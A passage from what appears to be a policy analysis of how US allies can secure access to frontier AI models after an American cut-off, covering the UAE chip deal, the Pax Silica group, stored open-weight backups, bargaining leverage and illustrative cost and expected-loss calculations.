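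He considers a weak national developer dangerous if ministers mistake it for a frontier one. It fails slowly, and while it reports progress, ministers put off negotiating for access. They may also press companies and officials to use its products. He gives the example of French civil servants who start meetings by struggling to log in to a national substitute for Zoom.

Ordinary subscriptions don't solve the problem either, since AI companies often change their prices and models, and foreign customers can rarely hold them to a promise. Leicht instead proposes "compute for access", in which a government backs the construction of data centres and an American developer agrees in return to supply models for public use and guarantee minimum terms for private buyers. Allies with spare land and power may have something valuable to offer, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which Americans'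 opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months.

Leicht distinguishes three risks, each with its own remedy.

| What the supplier might do | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|
| Raise prices or hold back the best version | Contracts and software that let buyers switch developers |
| Divert scarce computing power to its own training or home customers | Inference from several countries, and some domestic capacity |
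| Stop the service altogether | Secure domestic sites for security work, and a near-frontier developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback |

Import deals work well against high prices and shortages, which are probably more common than cut-offs. An allied provider might do no better, because a company with few chips also has to ration them. Leicht is less convincing on cut-offs, which he calls a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. American companies kept growing quickly after June, so the commercial penalty looks smaller, and less of a deterrent, than he expected.

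### What the United Arab Emirates has bought

The most developed agreement is with the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the democratic bloc. In May 2025 the United States agreed to help launch a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. That data centre would have more power than the EU requires of its seven gigafactories combined. In return, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large as its own and to align its security rules with Washington's, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE might receive 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

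The chips came slowly. The US issued the first export licences in October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans for its American investments (The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025)). These licences excluded G42, the Emirati company building the campus (Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact*). The UAE's ambassador did not confirm the first delivery until May 2026. In October, G42 still expected only 200 megawatts to be running by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)).

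The United States eased its controls on advanced AI chips in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out who can now receive the chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence-free chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 | Must become American companies or apply again |
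| Eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Covers their subsidiaries |
| Everyone else | No | Must apply for a licence or for approved status |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what it means to become an American company. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a report that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, was considering selling shares to American investors. G42 may therefore have to become less Emirati to keep its supply of chips.

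G42 is also testing a system that shows its American partners in real time how it uses their chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Other allies might benefit from copying this, because Lutnick's letter in June cited the danger that models would reach hostile intelligence services. But doing so would also let a foreign government see their workloads.

American officials said in March 2026 that their commitments to the UAE were "ironclad", provided that it could show it was keeping the chips secure (Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). But the published framework sets no minimum number of chips and doesn't promise access to any model. Emirati users lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. The Commerce Department issued the July rule without public consultation and could withdraw it the same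 way.

The UAE has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, nearly three times the cost of Leicht's laboratory, although it expects to earn a return on much of this. Few allied democracies could offer as much. Emirati money also goes to the AI companies themselves. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round as OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI may listen to a large shareholder, but owning shares gives an investor no say over an export order.

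The ambassador insists that "We are not hedging", but in July G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia, and its chief executive called such models "essential", according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*. This suggests that even the UAE, Washington's closest AI partner in the Gulf, wants models it can run without permission.

### What Pax Silica promises

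Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

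The declaration, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), commits its signatories only to an effort "to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The June order cut off all four of those allies six months after they signed. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the State Department published the list of countries that had signed the AI statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that they had agreed to favour growth over strict AI regulation. These countries accepted limits on their own AI policy without a firm promise of access to models in return.

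Members get "concierge" help in buying American AI products. But foreign companies appear ineligible for the consortia that sell complete packages under the US export programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. That would exclude Mistral and Cohere from packages sold to their own countries' allies.

Joining Pax Silica could also make it harder to build an alternative. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says Pax Silica commitments are incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could cover a laboratory shared by allies. It is not known whether officials sent the letter.

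### A backup that a country runs itself

Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining negotiated guarantees of access with domestic computing capacity, open-weight models, shared regional facilities, specialist training and basic cyber security. Their cost estimates are rough, giving only the order of magnitude.

| Element | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
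| Adapting an open-weight model to a language or field | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the large suppliers |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

Suppose a mid-sized country spends $150 million on inference, adapts three models at $5 million each and spends $30 million a year on testing and staff. Over four years, that comes to:

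$150 million + (3 × $5 million) + (4 × $30 million) = $285 million.

If every EU state, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia did the same, they would spend about $9.1 billion, less than half the $20 billion estimated earlier for one near-frontier developer. Larger countries would need more. Britain alone has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030.

Storing a model costs almost nothing, since even Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive at one byte per parameter. Running it is expensive, because Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $3.8 million at the price Mistral paid. A budget of $100 million would buy 26 such groups, before buildings and power. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second and each active request needed 50, together they could handle:

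26 × 64 × 500 ÷ 50 ≈ 16,600 requests at once.

That would serve about 330,000 employees if one in twenty were waiting for an answer at any moment. This is enough for a fairly large civil service but not for a national economy, and coding agents running all day would quickly use up the capacity.

A stored model also becomes outdated. A copy that is four months behind the frontier when a cut-off starts will be 16 months behind a year later, unless its owner can still download new versions. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model can handle much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but they call it "a floor, not parity" against attackers who have something better.

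They advise organisations to practise switching to the stored model regularly and to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. Since they count only the United States and China as producers, following that preference would require a Chinese supplier, which most allied defence ministries would refuse.

Leicht's data-centre deals could make stored weights more useful. If an American company stopped serving a country from a data centre there, the host government could requisition the chips and run an open model on them. This would be drastic, and the company might disable the equipment first, but the option makes a host country more secure than one whose models run in the United States.

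### Limits on open models

The US government may restrict open models too. In July 2026, the American industry split over reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese models. An association of small technology companies asked it to keep the Chinese models available, and a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued for open models in general on security grounds. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products compete with these models, lobbied for the opposite.

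A ban on hosting Chinese models would probably affect allies most. Few organisations have the hardware for the largest open models, so most rent them from cloud companies, many of them American. A hospital that used Claude and rented Kimi from an American cloud company as a backup could lose access to both if the US government restricted them. It would keep the backup if it had Kimi's weights and its own chips to run them.

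Beijing could stop new versions of Chinese models from reaching foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used the models to attack Chinese interests. Leicht thinks Chinese developers could stop giving away their best models once other countries depend on them.

A ministry that distrusts Chinese models could store an American open model, such as Amazon's Ergo, instead. This is only a partial solution because, as Leicht notes, companies struggle to earn money from strong models they give away. If American and Chinese releases both stopped, an allied developer might be the only source of new open models, which is probably the best remaining argument for having such a developer.

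### What allies can bargain with

Chatham House advises middle powers to find one or two parts of the AI supply chain where they can become indispensable, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade what those companies offer for long-term access to frontier models. The approach is cheap where such a company already exists, as ASML does in the Netherlands. But ASML sells its lithography machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, not to OpenAI, so the Dutch government would have to connect several companies' contracts to turn those machines into access to GPT-6.

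Chatham House treats the UAE as a case of "alignment", in which a country commits to one superpower in exchange for privileged access. It warns that this is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to keep providing that access, and recommends written terms on when either side may suspend the deal.

Brookings, which favours specialising in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids, wants allied governments to open their public contracts to one another's suppliers. This would give the suppliers steady customers and data from real use. Brookings thinks the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, about as much as Leicht's laboratory, though the money would also pay for power, chips and adopting AI in industry.

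Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, published by Cambridge's Bennett School, that countries gain bargaining power by forming small groups whose members have different specialities. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each do a different job in one supply chain for optical AI chips. Spreading the essential parts among several countries makes it harder for any one of them to coerce the rest.

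These authors disagree most about whether to use such positions as a threat. Leicht, unlike Brookings, wants middle powers to exploit them aggressively. Liu gives an example that supports caution. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Carrying out a threat pushes the other side to find alternatives, and American threats to withhold AI could have the same effect on allies.

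### Whether a guarantee would hold

A company cannot promise to defy its own government, so a contract with Anthropic gives a customer no protection from a US government order. Promises from the US government itself are stronger but have not lasted well. The preferential access that 18 close allies got under the January 2025 rule lasted less than four months. The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, which Leicht considers closest to his ideal agreement, had stalled by the time he wrote.

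Even a treaty would probably have an exception for national security, as trade agreements usually do. In 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs on steel from Canada and the EU. World Trade Organization panels rejected that justification in 2022 in cases brought by other countries, but the US government refused to change its policy.

No guarantee can therefore stop a determined president, but one can make a hasty cut-off less likely. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exceptions for allies. Consultation would give the State Department a say it lacked in June, and an agreed list of verified users would make the exceptions quicker to apply.

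The invented figures from earlier show what this might be worth to the bloc if its buyers rely on two American providers. Suppose a guarantee halves the chance of a government order and stored open models prevent 40% of the loss.

| Protection | Annual chance of losing American models | Cost if it happens | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04% | $100 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Guarantee | 2.04% | $100 billion | $2.0 billion |
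| Stored models | 4.04% | $60 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Both | 2.04% | $60 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Both, plus an allied follower that prevents half the loss | 2.04% | $51 billion | $1.0 billion |

A guarantee and stored models together remove 70% of the expected loss. Adding the follower saves only about $0.2 billion more a year, or $0.4 billion if the guarantee proves worthless. This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds even if American promises are quite doubtful. It depends much more on whether buyers can use the stored models.

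### Whether a weak provider improves the terms

In 2001 Brazil used a possible second supplier to get better terms from its existing one. It threatened to override the Swiss company Roche's patent on an AIDS drug, which a Brazilian state laboratory was ready to copy, and Roche cut its price by 40%. The copy would have worked as well as the original, but a follower's AI model would be worse than the leader's.

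A simple bargaining example shows why that matters. Suppose frontier models are worth $10 billion a year to a group of countries and cost an American supplier $1 billion to provide. If free open models are worth $6 billion to those countries, they will pay at most $4 billion for the better ones. If the two sides split the gain equally, the price is:

($1 billion + $4 billion) ÷ 2 = $2.5 billion.

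An allied model worth $7 billion would lower the price to $2 billion. A model worth less than the free ones would make no difference. An allied model would help most where buyers could not use the free models. If those buyers' best alternative were otherwise worth only $3 billion, the $7 billion model would cut their price from $4 billion to $2 billion.

In practice the effect on prices is probably smaller, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete for the same customers. A weak provider would also do little to dissuade a government from restricting access to a model it fears will reach its enemies, since only a provider with equally capable models would make the restriction pointless. A weak provider could help more against deliberate coercion, because a country that can keep its offices and hospitals running has less to fear from a threat to cut off supply.

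Leicht insists that support for a follower should not favour it over imports. Governments could, for example, pay Mistral a standing fee to deliver new model weights regularly and reserve computing power for emergencies, while leaving everyone free to use Claude or GPT in the meantime.
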